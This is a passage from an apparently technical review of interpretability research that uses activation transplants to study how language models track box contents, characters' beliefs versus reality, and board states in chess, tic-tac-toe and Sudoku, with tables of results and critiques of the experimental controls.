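### Whether the findings conflict

The box studies conclude that models work out the answer when asked, while the count and object-history transplants carry information forward from earlier events. Part of the difference comes from which tokens were copied. The test after the box exchange copied a single full stop, whereas Dai and Fan copied the whole line describing the second exchange, in most layers. Their counting results also show that a state can be spread over at least eight tokens, so the weak effect at the full stop doesn't rule out a record spread over the whole sentence.

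The tasks also reward different strategies. In the box texts, the answer is already a word in the text, and a model can handle one exchange by redirecting one lookup. The paper on put, remove and move events gives this as a possible reason its models didn't behave like the permutation models. A running count appears nowhere in the text, so a model can't look it up. With two exchanges, the second can move an object that the first has just moved, so it helps to combine them early. Training also matters, because the permutation models had to output the state after every token, while an ordinary language model only has to predict the next word.

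There is good evidence that these language models don't keep a complete, updated list of every box at one token, but it doesn't support the broader claim that they never update anything until the question arrives. The activations in the object histories might hold new locations or redirected pointers like those in the box circuit, and the transplants so far can't distinguish the two. Dai and Fan's second design could help if applied to the box texts, using an earlier event that differs and a later one with identical wording, followed by questions about every box. Stored new contents should still appear in the answers if the experimenter freezes the original object tokens and blocks attention to them from the question onwards, whereas the model would be unable to retrieve the contents through a pointer.

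## Transplanting a character's beliefs between stories

In the best-known false-belief test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne then moves it to a box. A child who has watched this has to say where Sally will look for the marble. The right answer is the basket, because Sally didn't see the move. A child who says "the box" has given the marble's location instead of Sally's belief about it.

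In a story, a marble has one true location, but each character may have a different belief about where it is, or no belief at all. A causal model therefore needs a variable for each combination of character and object, with "unknown" as one possible value. A transplant should change one character's belief without changing the other characters' beliefs or the marble's true location. The most detailed attempt at this is the study of lookbacks by Prakash and colleagues, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026.

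### Stories about who knows what

The CausalToM dataset consists of short stories with two characters, two containers and two contents. In one story, "Bob grabs an opaque bottle and fills it with beer", and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. Each question is about what one character believes one container holds, so each story allows four questions. Three of the dataset's four templates include statements about who can observe whom. The dataset draws on 103 names, 21 containers and 23 contents.

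The prompt begins by stating that a character forms a belief only by acting or by observing an action, and that the model should answer "unknown" if the character has no belief about the container. For example, if nothing in the story lets Carla see Bob, the model should answer "unknown" when asked what Carla believes about the bottle. Because the prompt supplies these rules, the experiments show how a model applies them, but not whether it would follow them unprompted.

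Each container in CausalToM is full from the first action onwards and its contents never change, so no character has a false belief. Carla either knows what the bottle holds or has no belief about it. The stories test whether the model tracks missing knowledge, while Sally's case also requires it to distinguish an outdated belief from the truth.

Most models did badly even on these stories. Of the 15 that Prakash and colleagues tried, only the first three in this table exceeded 80% accuracy on both kinds of story:

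| Model | Without visibility statements | With visibility statements |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 95.2% | 92.3% |
| Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct | 88.3% | 97.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 96.2% | 91.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, before instruction tuning | 86.5% | 43.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 72.2% | 31.0% |

They ran the swaps on those three models. Each experiment used 80 cases that the model answered correctly. The layer numbers below are for Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers.

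### Pointer, address and payload

A lookback retrieves information by matching two copies of the same reference. One copy, the address, is stored at an earlier token with the payload, which is the information to be retrieved. The other copy, the pointer, is stored at a later token. When the pointer matches the address, attention at the later token selects the earlier token and copies the payload from it. Similarly, a cloakroom attendant finds a coat by matching the number on the owner's ticket to the number on the coat.

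In a transformer, the match is a dot product. If r_t is the residual vector at the later token and r_s the vector at the earlier one, an attention head gives the earlier token a weight proportional to

exp((W_Q r_t) · (W_K r_s) / √d),

where W_Q and W_K are the head's query and key matrices and d is the length of the vectors they produce. Pointer and address don't have to be identical, as long as they line up after these multiplications. The head then copies W_V r_s, which carries the payload.

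Prakash and colleagues propose that the model uses two lookbacks to answer a question about a belief. The references are ordering IDs, the marks of first, second and so on that earlier work had found in lists of boxes. In the story above, Bob, the bottle and the beer each get a 1, and Carla, the cup and the coffee each get a 2. The causal model then works like this:

1. The token "beer" receives the address (1, 1), for the first character and the first container, and "coffee" receives (2, 2).
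2. A question about Carla and the cup creates the pointer (2, 2) at the final token, the colon after "Answer".
3. In the *binding lookback*, this pointer matches the address at "coffee" and retrieves that token's own ordering ID, which is 2 for "second drink".
4. In the *answer lookback*, "second drink" becomes a pointer in turn. It leads to "coffee" again and retrieves the word itself.

The model retrieves information from the same token twice, first its place in the order and then its content. The model processes the story before the question. Prakash and colleagues suggest that storing addresses beside useful information lets it avoid working out answers to every possible question in advance.

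A question about Carla and the bottle creates the pointer (2, 1), which matches neither address, and the right answer is "unknown". The published pseudocode has no rule for this case, although several of the experiments start from it.

### Working back from the answer

The researchers first ran coarse swaps to find which tokens matter. The base story was about David and Carla but the question was about Bob, so the model answered "unknown". In the source story, Bob took David's place. Copying the activations at this character's name from source to base changed the answer to "beer". Similar swaps for the containers and drinks showed that the drink's identity moves directly from its own token to the final token in later layers. Information about the character and container reaches the final token earlier, and the drink's identity then replaces it.

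To find out what this information is, they tested the variables of the causal model one by one, starting from the answer. The base in the table below is always the story of Bob's beer and Carla's coffee, with a question about Carla and the cup, and its ordinary answer is "coffee". Every source puts Carla's sentence before Bob's. Prakash and colleagues use these pairs:

| Variable | Tokens copied | Drinks in the source | Source's own answer | Predicted answer | Layers where the swap works |
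|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The answer itself | Final colon | New (tea, water) | tea | tea | After 56 |
| Pointer to the answer | Final colon | New (tea, water) | tea | beer | 34–52 |
| Address and payload | Both drinks | Same | coffee | beer | 33–38 |
| Original ordering IDs | Characters and containers, with the drinks frozen | New (tea, water) | tea | beer | 20–34 |

The first two rows are from the earlier layer sweep at the colon, where the vector first holds a pointer to the answer's position and later the answer itself. Swapping the vector after layer 56 produced "tea" in all 80 cases. Swapping it from layer 34 to layer 52 produced "beer", which is more informative because it is not the ordinary answer to either story. The query matrices of attention heads in the later layers also line up with the subspace that holds this pointer, which fits the account but is only a correlation.

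**Address and payload.** Carla has the coffee in both stories of this pair, and only the order of the sentences differs. The swap copies the vectors at "beer" and "coffee" in the source to the same words in the base. The model then answered "beer", most reliably when the swap was in layers 33 to 38. If the vectors linked each drink to a name, the answer would have stayed "coffee". Beer comes second in the source, so its vector carries the address (2, 2), which the model looks up to answer the base question. In these stories, then, the model links a drink to Carla mainly through her position as the second character rather than her name.

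Prakash and colleagues call the original ordering IDs the source reference, a term unrelated to the source run. Swapping these IDs works only with the drinks frozen. The question's pointer then changes from (2, 2) to (1, 1), while "beer" keeps the address (1, 1).

The ranges also come in a sensible order. The ordering IDs matter first at the names and containers, then at the drinks, then at the final token, and the word itself appears last.

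Another group of swaps separated the character's ordering ID from the container's, and these come closest to giving a character a new belief. In the base story, Carla fills a cup with tea and Bob then fills a bottle with water. Asked what Carla believes the bottle contains, the model correctly answers "unknown". In the source story, Bob comes first and Carla second. Copying the source's vector at "Carla" in the question into the base changes the answer to "water".

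The swap changed the pointer from (1, 2) to (2, 2), and the second character in the base is Bob. The result is better described as the model answering as if the question were about Bob, who knew about the water all along, than as Carla learning what is in the bottle. The transplant changed which character the model looked up and left what each character knows unchanged.

### Who can see whom

The other stories specify who can observe whom. In the base, Carla fills a cup with beer, Bob fills a bottle with coffee, and neither can see the other. The model answers "unknown" when asked what Carla believes the bottle contains. In the source, Carla uses tea, Bob uses water, and Carla can see Bob, so the answer is "water". If a swap transfers only the fact that Carla can see Bob, the model should answer "coffee" for the base, which again is not the normal answer for either story.

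Prakash and colleagues expected a third lookback here, using a *visibility ID* that the model forms at the sentence about who sees whom. The address stays at that sentence, and the pointer goes to the later tokens. When the two match, the model retrieves information about the observed character and uses it to answer questions about the observer.

The earlier swaps of the visibility sentence (layers 10 to 23) and of the question and answer (after layer 31) fit this account. Between these two ranges, the swap worked only when both were copied. Prakash and colleagues' explanation is that the address and pointer then come from the same run, so they match.

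However, a simpler process with no pointer would leave the same gap. Suppose a dozen attention heads in layers 24 to 31 each carry part of the visibility information straight from the sentence to the question. At layer 27, swapping the sentence changes only what the later heads carry, and swapping the question changes only what the earlier heads have already delivered, so moving all the information requires swapping both. The gap is good evidence for where the information moves from the sentence to the question, but a direct test of the pointer would have to change the heads' queries and keys separately, as the study of exchanged boxes did.

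It is also unclear what the visibility lookback retrieves. Prakash and colleagues blocked attention from the second visibility sentence to the first one, to the story sentence about the observed character, or to both, and then restored it one layer at a time. All three blocks lowered interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). Up to about layer 15, this may only mean that the second visibility sentence had not yet received the characters' ordering IDs. Accuracy stayed low after that, especially when they blocked attention to both sentences, so the second visibility sentence must collect something else from the earlier text. They speculate that this payload is the observed character's ordering ID.

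### BigToM and the other models

CausalToM's stories are so uniform that a model might handle them differently from other stories. Prakash and colleagues therefore repeated some of the swaps in Llama-3-70B-Instruct on BigToM, an existing benchmark with more varied stories and questions about both true and false beliefs. They could not repeat every swap because many BigToM stories stop making sense after a small edit. They describe the results as preliminary.

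| Swap | Layers in CausalToM | Layers in BigToM |
|---|---|---|
| Pointer to the answer | 34–52 | 33–51 |
| The answer itself | After 56 | After 59 |
| Visibility sentence only | 10–23 | Up to 17 |
| Question only | After 31 | After 26 |
| Both | From 10 onwards | All layers |

The pointer swap is the most striking intervention because its base and source are unrelated stories. Each story has two possible states. The base's answer is its second state, "almond milk", and the source's answer is its first, "thrilling plot". Copying the source's final-token vector into the base changed the base's answer to "oat milk", its own first state, which the content of the source's answer can't explain.

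In false-belief stories, though, the first state mentioned is often also the one the character saw before something changed. The transplanted vector might encode either "the first state mentioned" or "the state before the change". These swaps don't distinguish the two, but swaps using stories that mention the later state first would.

The learned subspaces did not transfer between the two datasets. In both, the final token holds a pointer to the correct state, but the directions that encode the pointer differ considerably. A subspace trained on CausalToM therefore cannot be used to intervene on beliefs in general, even within one model.

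Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct showed the same overall pattern on CausalToM. Prakash and colleagues copied only whole vectors in these models, since searching for subspaces would have taken too much computation. The mechanism is unlikely to be specific to one network, because the pattern held across two model families and a roughly 30-fold range of sizes.

### What two characters leave open

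Most of these swaps predict that the model will name the other drink. Each story has only two drinks, so a swap that merely steered the model away from the right one could produce the same answer. Prakash and colleagues partly address this with stories that have three characters, three containers and three contents. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct solved these when no character could see any other, and the swaps again fitted the binding and answer lookbacks. When the stories stated who could see whom, none of the three models solved them consistently, so there was no reliable behaviour to explain.

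That failure matters for the visibility result. In a story with two characters, Carla sees either everything or only her own action. The model could find "coffee" from the bottle alone and use the visibility sentence only to choose between answering "coffee" and "unknown". The swap would then move a yes-or-no signal that doesn't encode whom Carla saw. A story in which Carla sees Bob but not Dan would separate the two possibilities, but the models become unreliable on exactly this kind of story.

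Order also identifies items unusually well when there are only two or three of them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call the setting narrow for this reason, and point out that the question always asks for the last item in its clause. With ten characters in a story, a model would probably also need the lexical and reflexive mechanisms that they found in longer lists, and the finding that Carla's name hardly matters may not hold.

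The stories also involve only one level of belief. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (2026) tests nested questions, which ask what one character thinks another thinks, and so on. On questions designed to resist shortcuts, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B were right only about 10% of the time when they answered directly. On four-level questions, 75% of Gemma's wrong answers and 50% of Qwen's were correct answers to a version of the question with fewer levels.

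Blocking attention to parts of the story revealed the source of these errors. When the models answered correctly, blocking the paragraph that supports the full question lowered the answer's log probability by 12 to 17, which divides its probability by at least 160,000. When they answered the shorter question by mistake, blocking that paragraph had little effect. Blocking the paragraph that supports the shorter question had the largest effect in 81% of these errors for Gemma and 90% for Qwen. The models successfully retrieved evidence, but for the wrong perspective. They have few opportunities to make this mistake in two-character stories with one level of belief.

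### Belief or binding?

The binding and answer lookbacks are not specific to belief. If the question were "What did Carla put in the cup?", the same pointer would match the same address and retrieve "coffee". Prakash and colleagues place their work in the research on how models bind names to attributes, and say that reasoning about beliefs relies on these binding processes. One control is to repeat every swap with a question that doesn't mention belief. If swaps at the same tokens and layers worked equally well, the simplest conclusion would be that the model looks up who did what.

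However, binding a container to its contents is not enough to answer all the questions. A model that only tracked this binding would answer "beer" when asked what Carla believes the bottle contains, since the bottle contains beer. The three models usually answer "unknown", so their answers depend on the character as well as the container. Their answers also change when the story lets one character observe another, even though the containers' contents stay the same.

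Steele and colleagues found a similar dependence in Qwen2.5-7B by editing the text instead of the activations. In the story of Carol and the two painters, changing which painter she sees changed the answer about her belief in 99% of 200 cases. When the text stated what a character believes, adding a clause about what that character could see changed none of the answers. They conclude that a stated belief needs no lookback because the text already supplies its value, whereas the model has to work out a belief that depends on what someone saw. Working out such a belief takes more than linking a name to a colour, but editing the text cannot show where in the network this happens.

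Some parts of a network may also specialise in belief. *Mechanist* (2026) describes an AI system that searches for mechanisms inside other models and, in Pythia models, identified separate attention heads for personal belief and for belief attributed to someone else. Ablations supported both roles. Because the experiments disabled heads and did not transplant anything, they show that the heads are needed but not what information they carry.

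The evidence supports the claim that these models track beliefs in a modest sense. In short stories with explicit rules, they identify the character and container in a question, account for what the text says about who can see whom, and retrieve the matching content. Steele and colleagues take no position on whether such internal states meet philosophers' criteria for belief, which include accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. The transplants are mainly evidence about use, since they change the answer by changing the state. They provide much less evidence about coherence, because each swap checks the answer to a single question. If a transplant had really changed what Carla believes about the bottle, it should also change where she looks for a drink and what she tells Bob, but CausalToM has no questions about either.

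## Separating what a character believes from what is true

No character in CausalToM has a false belief, so the swaps in those stories can't show how a model separates a false belief from the facts. A shorter text makes the conflict explicit: "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." A capable model completes "Anna thinks the cup is" with "blue" and "In fact the cup is" with "red". While reading, the model might mark "blue" as Anna's belief and "red" as the fact. Or it might store both colours in the same way and choose between them when it completes the sentence.

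### Earlier evidence from probes

*Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024) used probes to look for both what is true in a story and what a character believes. In one story, from the BigToM benchmark, Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk and a coworker replaces it with almond milk. Noor sees the swap in only one version of the story. Each story came with a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains almond milk", and probes on the attention heads of Mistral-7B-Instruct predicted whether the statement was true and whether Noor believed it. Probes on many heads predicted the truth accurately, but only those on a small group of heads in the middle layers reached 80% accuracy for Noor's belief.

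The truth may be easier to decode than Noor's belief. The almond-milk statement is true whether or not Noor is watching, so a probe could succeed by detecting that the statement names the later of the two milks. Noor's belief also depends on what Noor saw, so a linear probe can decode it only if the model has already combined that with the order of the milks.

*Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* (Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2024) found the same difference in 12 models from the Pythia and Llama-2 families. Probes could usually read the truth from the first layers, with 95% accuracy even in a 70-million-parameter model. They could read the character's belief only from the middle layers, with about 80% accuracy in Llama-2 13B and 60% in Pythia 12B. Adding an unrelated statement or ten random tokens to the prompt lowered accuracy for the character's belief but hardly affected accuracy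 for the truth. Probes trained on shuffled labels stayed at chance, so the belief probes were not just fitting noise.

Zhu and colleagues also steered the models by pushing activations along a direction that marks a statement as false but believed by the character. The table shows accuracy before and after steering.

| Stories answered correctly | Mistral-7B | DeepSeek-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Character has a false belief | 33% → 66% | 47% → 74% |
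| Character has a true belief | 95% → 85% | 73% → 63% |
| Both versions of the same story | 31% → 58% | 37% → 38% |

Steering with the direction for the character's belief alone did not help, and Mistral's accuracy on false beliefs fell to 30%. In DeepSeek, accuracy rose on false beliefs but fell on true ones, and the share of stories with both versions right barely changed. A general push towards the older answer, "oat milk", would produce much the same pattern. Mistral's results are more encouraging because it answered both versions correctly much more often. Another steering method, from Bortoletto and colleagues, similarly raised this share from 35% to 66% in Llama-2 13B.

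*Agentic Large Language Models*, a survey from October 2026, concludes from the probes of Zhu and colleagues that the model represents what a character believes separately from what is true. The probes show that both can be decoded from the model, and the steering experiments show that some related direction affects its answers. Neither shows where in the model one is selected over the other.

### One text, two colours

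In July 2026, Steele and colleagues, whose painted-cup stories appeared earlier, used swaps at two positions to study the difference between belief and truth. Each text in their main experiment gives the colour a character thinks an object is and the object's real colour, which is different, in random order. It ends with "Anna thinks the cup is", "In fact the cup is" or just "The cup is". The models usually complete "The cup is" with the real colour.

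The experiments used open-weight models from the Qwen2.5, Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B families. Most were base models, which have had no instruction tuning and tend to repeat the most recent colour, so the prompts began with a few worked examples in different wording. When asked about Anna, the models then gave the believed colour in 82% to 100% of cases and the real colour in at most 3%. From the same examples, a 3-billion-parameter model learned only a strategy that depended on the order of the clauses, so the swaps were limited to models with at least 7 billion parameters.

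### A store that holds the colour but not its owner

The researchers first used distributed alignment search (DAS) at the colour word to train a subspace so that copying it from a source with another colour changed the answer about Anna's belief to the source's colour. They then tested the same subspace, without retraining, on the question about reality. Copying a subspace that held "the colour Anna believes in" should not have changed the answer to that question.

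They measured the effect relative to what the subspace achieves on its own question:

transfer = (effect on the other question − effect of a random subspace) / (effect on its own question − effect of a random subspace).

If a subspace changes 100% of answers to its own question and 90% of answers to the other, and a random one changes 3%, transfer is (90 − 3)/(100 − 3), or about 90%. Measured transfer was 95% in Qwen2.5-14B, 89% in Mistral and 87% in OLMo-2. It stayed high at five layers between a quarter and three quarters of the way through Qwen2.5-7B, and reached 94% in the 14B model when materials replaced colours. Steele and colleagues call this subspace a value slot, a store for the colour that doesn't record whose colour it is.

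The simplest explanation is that the subspace holds the identity of the colour word. Replacing "blue" with "green" would change the answer in either clause, so high transfer is not very surprising. Repeating the swap at the embedding layer would show how much of the effect comes from the word alone.

By contrast, a probe at the same token in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct identified whether a colour word stood in the belief clause or the reality clause with 100% accuracy in layers 1 to 28. The probe can do this because "believes" or "In reality" comes earlier in the clause, and attention can carry that information to the colour word. But the part of the vector that supplies the colour doesn't select between the two perspectives.

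The rest of the vector at the colour word could still matter, because the model might use the clause information there to find the right colour when it answers a question about Anna. A subspace trained to move colours would leave that information in place. Swapping only the clause information between the two colour words would test this.

### Beliefs that the model has to infer

The text can also leave Anna's belief unstated, so the model has to infer it from which painter Anna saw. Steele and colleagues trained one subspace on stated beliefs and another on inferred ones, then tested each on the other kind of belief. In the base models, transfer ranged from 74% to 97%. Each subspace had eight dimensions, and the two shared about three of them.

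Transfer was less symmetric in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The subspace for inferred beliefs transferred to stated ones at 89%, but transfer in the other direction was only 47%. Steele and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning strengthens the inference-specific part of the representation. Overall, the results support a common store for the colour, whether the belief is stated or inferred, but the colour word itself could again account for much of the transfer.

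### Changing which colour the model reads

The second group of swaps was at the last token of the question. Suppose the base is "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red. The cup is", which the model completes with "red". The source describes somebody's belief about a different object in a third colour, such as a green box. The possible results are:

| What the swap moves | Answer |
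|---|---|
| Nothing relevant | red |
| The source's colour | green |
| The choice to read a belief | blue |

The key control is that the source's object has a third colour. If it were also blue, the answer "blue" could mean either that the swap had changed the perspective or that it had carried over the object's colour.

In all three families, the swap produced the base's own believed colour, not the source's, in 100% of cases. Swaps from a source about reality did the reverse, changing answers about belief to the base's real colour in every case. Steele and colleagues call the subspace at this position a router. It selects between the stored colours without changing them.

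The selectors for belief and for reality are different subspaces, nearly at right angles to each other. Using the wrong one recovered at most 28% of the right one's effect, just under the 30% limit that the researchers had set before they ran Mistral and OLMo-2. The main results were well below that:

| Model | Transfer of the colour store between questions | Largest effect of the wrong selector |
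|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 95% | 16% |
| Mistral-7B | 89% | 0% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 87% | 1% |

Like the swap of Carla's name in the drinks stories, this swap changes what the model looks up without giving Anna a new belief.

### Removing the selector

A trained swap can succeed through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use, so Steele and colleagues also removed each selector from runs without any transplant. The table shows how often the model still gave the right colour.

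| Model | Question about belief | Question about reality |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 95.6% → 0.0% | 100.0% → 2.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% → 0% | 77% → 2% |

The answers moved towards the competing colour. Removing a random subspace of the same size, or the selector from the wrong position, had almost no effect. This is strong evidence that OLMo-2 depends on these directions in ordinary runs. The evidence from Qwen is weaker because Qwen scored only 60% on belief questions before the removal. Removal also can't rule out every misleading pathway, as the three-unit network showed.

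### The control that failed

Copying the belief selector into a question that already asks about a belief should leave the answer unchanged, but in Qwen it disrupted some answers. Steele and colleagues attribute this to source texts that produce slightly unusual activations for such questions, and they treat it as a limitation of the technique. In Mistral, the score for leaving answers unchanged was 0.667, against 0.633 for a random baseline, so the control was not very informative.

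This control matters because each text contains only two colours. When the answer is supposed to change, a swap that makes the model read the belief gives the same result as one that makes it read the other colour. The two differ when the answer should stay the same, which is the case this control tests.

The verb "thinks" may encourage a similar shortcut. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) tested 41 open-weight models on stories in which somebody moves an object while its owner is present or absent. Only 14 models responded reliably to whether the owner was present, and the best reached 74.5% accuracy, compared with 82.7% for people. Both people and models were more likely to give the outdated location after "John thinks" than after a phrase like "John looks in the". In the cup texts, the belief is always false, so a model could answer correctly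 by choosing whichever colour is not the real one. Adding a second character who believes the cup is a third colour would expose this rule, because the model would then have to distinguish Anna's belief from the other character's.

The texts also come from only a few templates. Qwen2.5-7B answered both kinds of question well enough on only one of five samples of texts, although the 14B model did so on all five. The experiments locate the selector at a token but not in particular attention heads, so they don't show whether it is the pointer in the lookback account.

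### Paintings, the past and hypotheticals

If the selector were specific to belief, it should not work for "In the painting, the cup is green" or "Yesterday the cup was green". Steele, Wen and Han (2026) report in a companion paper, *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, that it does carry over. They trained a subspace on one kind of context, such as hypotheticals, and applied it to others, including belief and the past. On a scale where 0% is the effect of a random subspace and 100% is the trained subspace's effect on the context it was trained on, transfer averaged 73% in Qwen2.5-3B, 89% in Pythia-2.8B and 71% in Falcon3-3B. They had set 70% in advance as the threshold for a shared mechanism, which two of the three models only just passed. Subspaces trained on paintings transferred least well.

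This is compatible with separate selectors for belief and reality, since contexts that depart from reality could share one selector while reality has its own. But other results in the companion paper complicate the idea of a single mechanism. The selectors for "Alice believes" and "Alice used to believe" had no effect on each other's questions, even though the colour store transferred almost completely. Steele and colleagues leave open whether a direct comparison would also show separate selectors for two simple contexts, such as a painting and a belief.

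The main transfer tests also used models of about 3 billion parameters, and the belief study found that a model of that size could not reliably keep belief and reality apart. The training rewarded answers in the source's colour, so some of the transfer could come from moving the colour. For paintings in Qwen, a control with a different colour in the source is evidence against this, because the source's colour appeared in at most 13% of answers.

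### Whether to call it belief

Two claims are easy to confuse here. One is that the model represents Anna as believing that the cup is blue. The other is that the model itself believes something, for example that the cup is red. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four criteria for the second claim, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

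- Accuracy: it is mostly right about matters on which the model should have true beliefs.
- Coherence: it stays consistent across rewordings and logical combinations of sentences.
- Uniformity: it works in the same way across a wide range of subjects.
- Use: it guides what the model does.

A probe's accuracy alone is easy to overrate. Herrmann and Levinstein describe probes that identified true sentences with more than 80% accuracy, but whose accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% when the sentences included negations such as "Paris is not the capital of France".

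In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) used probes and steering to test language models against the four criteria. They found high accuracy in large models, reliable effects on behaviour, moderate coherence, and directions that were consistent across subjects when the training data were diverse. They conclude that we could attribute beliefs to these models under some philosophical accounts, such as minimal functionalism.

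The cup experiments can't support that conclusion, because "In reality the cup is red" is a premise of the text rather than something the model has reason to believe. The criteria are still a useful guide for the claim about Anna. The removal test is good evidence of use. A selector trained on "believes" also worked for "reckons" and "is convinced" in one Qwen model, which is a little evidence of coherence. Uniformity is harder to judge, because if the same selector also works for paintings and hypotheticals, it applies broadly but it is less clear that it represents belief as such.

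One result in the companion paper is evidence against a single state that guides everything the model does. Steele and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-3B a rule that sends blue and green objects to Anna and red and brown ones to Ben. Swapping one subspace changed the colour the model reported in every case but never changed who received the object. Swapping another always changed the recipient but changed the reported colour in only 32% of cases. The separation was less clean in Falcon3, where swapping the subspace for the reported colour also changed the recipient in 49% of cases. A transplant that changes an answer may therefore leave the model's inferences unchanged.

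Anthropic applies a related standard to facts that training has implanted in a model. It tests whether the model uses the fact in related contexts, maintains it under pressure and represents it like genuine knowledge. Implausible facts were brittle, and their internal representations differed from those of genuine knowledge.

On the evidence so far, these models represent Anna's belief in the limited sense that they retrieve the right colour when asked about Anna and depend on a particular subspace to do so. A stronger test would combine the cup texts with a rule. Suppose Anna puts blue cups on the shelf and green cups in the sink. After a swap that changes the believed colour from blue to green, the model should predict that Anna will put the cup in the sink but still answer that the cup is actually red.

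## Transplanting squares and other states in small simulated worlds

A story about Anna's cup supports only a few questions, so it can test a transplant in only a few ways. A board game allows many more tests, because the rules determine every legal move after a swap and an experimenter can check all of them in the output of one run. The true state of the board is also always known, and for a small game a program can list every position. Tic-tac-toe has 5,478 reachable boards, or 765 if rotations and reflections count as the same board.

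These worlds differ in how much the network has to work out. The chess network Leela and the tic-tac-toe models receive the board as input, so a swap close to the input does little more than edit the board. A model that reads a list of Othello moves has to compute the colour of every disc.

### In Leela, the important square changes with depth

Leela has a separate residual vector for each of the 64 squares in each of its 15 layers. Jenner and colleagues copied one square's vector at one layer from a slightly altered position into the run on the original puzzle, then measured how far the log odds of the winning move fell.

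In the main example, White wins by moving a knight to g6. Black's only reply is to capture it with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. The altered position differs from the original on h6. In early layers, the swap has the largest effect at h6. In middle layers, the effect is largest at h4, where the rook will land two moves later, and in late layers it is largest at g6, where the knight lands now.

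The averages over 22,500 puzzles follow the same order. In layer 10, swapping the square where the third move lands lowered the log odds of the winning move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Jenner and colleagues also measured the most damaging square in each puzzle other than the altered square and the landing squares of the first and third moves. Swapping that square lowered the log odds by 0.55 on average, enough to reduce 50% to 37%.

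The early result is close to automatic, as in any layer sweep. The late result is too, because Leela computes a move's final score only from the vectors at the move's start and end squares. The result for h4 is more informative because that square is empty in both positions, so its two vectors can differ only in what Leela computed about it from the rest of the board.

One attention head in layer 12 accounts for part of the shift from h4 to g6, because it often moves information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. Setting the attention weight between those two squares to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, a much larger effect than removing the head's other 4,095 weights together. But in puzzles where the opponent's reply lands on a different square from the first move, removing the other weights had a larger effect, so the head may have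 another function there.

These swaps show where Leela stores information about a future move, but not what the information is. The vector at h4 could represent a rook giving checkmate or just mark the square as important. To find out, an experimenter would need to take the vector from a position with a different plan involving h4 and predict which new first move Leela should choose.

### Tic-tac-toe boards

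Nagar and Tan did predict the new move. They trained small language models by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct moves in the right format, and described the boards in words. For the swaps, they built 100 pairs of boards. In each pair, the same player is to move, and the boards differ only in where one of the opponent's pieces stands, so two squares change. Each board has one best move, which differs between the two boards.

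Two different reachable boards with the same player to move must differ in at least two squares. X moves first, so a reachable board has either equal numbers of X's and O's or one extra X. Turning an X into an O changes the difference by two, which makes the board unreachable. Adding or removing a single piece changes whose turn it is.

Without a swap, the model played the base board's best move in 72 pairs and the source board's in 10. Nagar and Tan then copied the whole residual vector at the answer position in layer 25 of 28, and the model played the source board's best move in 66 pairs. The same swap in layers 13, 17 and 21 did not change its behaviour.

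Layer 25 is late, and the predicted answer is the source's own, so the vector might contain the finished move. A control that used an unrelated board as the source had an effect in only 12 of 100 cases. The appendix describes these as cases where the unrelated board's own move transferred. If so, a finished move is an unlikely explanation, because it should transfer from any board. But if they are cases where the model played the paired board's best move, as the comparison with 66 would suggest, the control rules out only general disruption.

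The failures in earlier layers are also ambiguous. The answer position may not hold the board yet, or later layers may read the board again from the words that describe it. Swapping activations at those words would help distinguish these explanations.

The paper also describes a narrower swap that copies only a cluster of sparse-autoencoder features between boards that differ in one square. By the counting argument above, the boards in every such pair also differ in whose turn it is. The procedure replaces the whole vector with a reconstruction, which could change the move by itself. The success rates above are for swapping the whole vector.

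### Sudoku by row, column and box

Even with perfectly matched boards, a single square may be the wrong thing to transplant. Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, trained an eight-layer transformer on step-by-step Sudoku solutions, in which most tokens place a digit in a cell. The model solved 97.5% of new puzzles, but linear probes for the digit in each cell never exceeded about 80% accuracy. Whether a placement is legal depends on which digits already appear in the cell's row, column and box, and probes for this information were perfect in the middle layers.

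Their swap targets this form of the state. Suppose the model is about to place a 9 in row 3, column 5. The base is the grid before that step and the source is the grid after it. The swap changes the base vector along three probe directions, for a 9 in row 3, in column 5 and in the box that contains the cell:

x′ = x_base + Σ (w · x_source − w · x_base) w,

where each w is one of the directions, scaled to length one. If the model uses this record, it should treat the 9 as already present and stop predicting the placement.

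The swap in layer 4 lowered the placement's average logit from 16.8 to −7.9 over 300 grids and changed the top prediction in 99.7% of them. The new top prediction was a legal placement on the original grid 73% of the time, so the swap hadn't simply broken the model.

This is the published intervention most similar to a single-square swap in Othello, but it has two weaknesses. The source is the next step of the same solution, and its newest token is the placement itself, so the copied components may carry the information that this placement has just happened. Consistent with this, the swap changed the top prediction in 98.7% of grids at the earliest layer tested, even though the record of rows, columns and boxes becomes stable only around layer 4. The formula also adds three separate changes, so the result will not match the source's values exactly unless the directions are at right angles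 to one another.

A more demanding test would copy only the component for a 9 in row 3. The model should then rule out a 9 in every empty cell of that row and keep its other predictions unchanged. General disruption would be unlikely to produce that pattern.

### Hidden states that the model can only estimate

In these games, the moves determine the state, but *Beliefs in feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) studied a world whose state an observer has to estimate. Two simple random machines exchange symbols, and each has a hidden state that affects what it sends. A transformer receives the symbols and predicts the next one. The best possible predictor keeps a belief about each machine, meaning a probability for each of that machine's possible hidden states, and updates it by Bayes' rule after every symbol. The researchers can compute these beliefs and the correct probability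 of each next symbol exactly.

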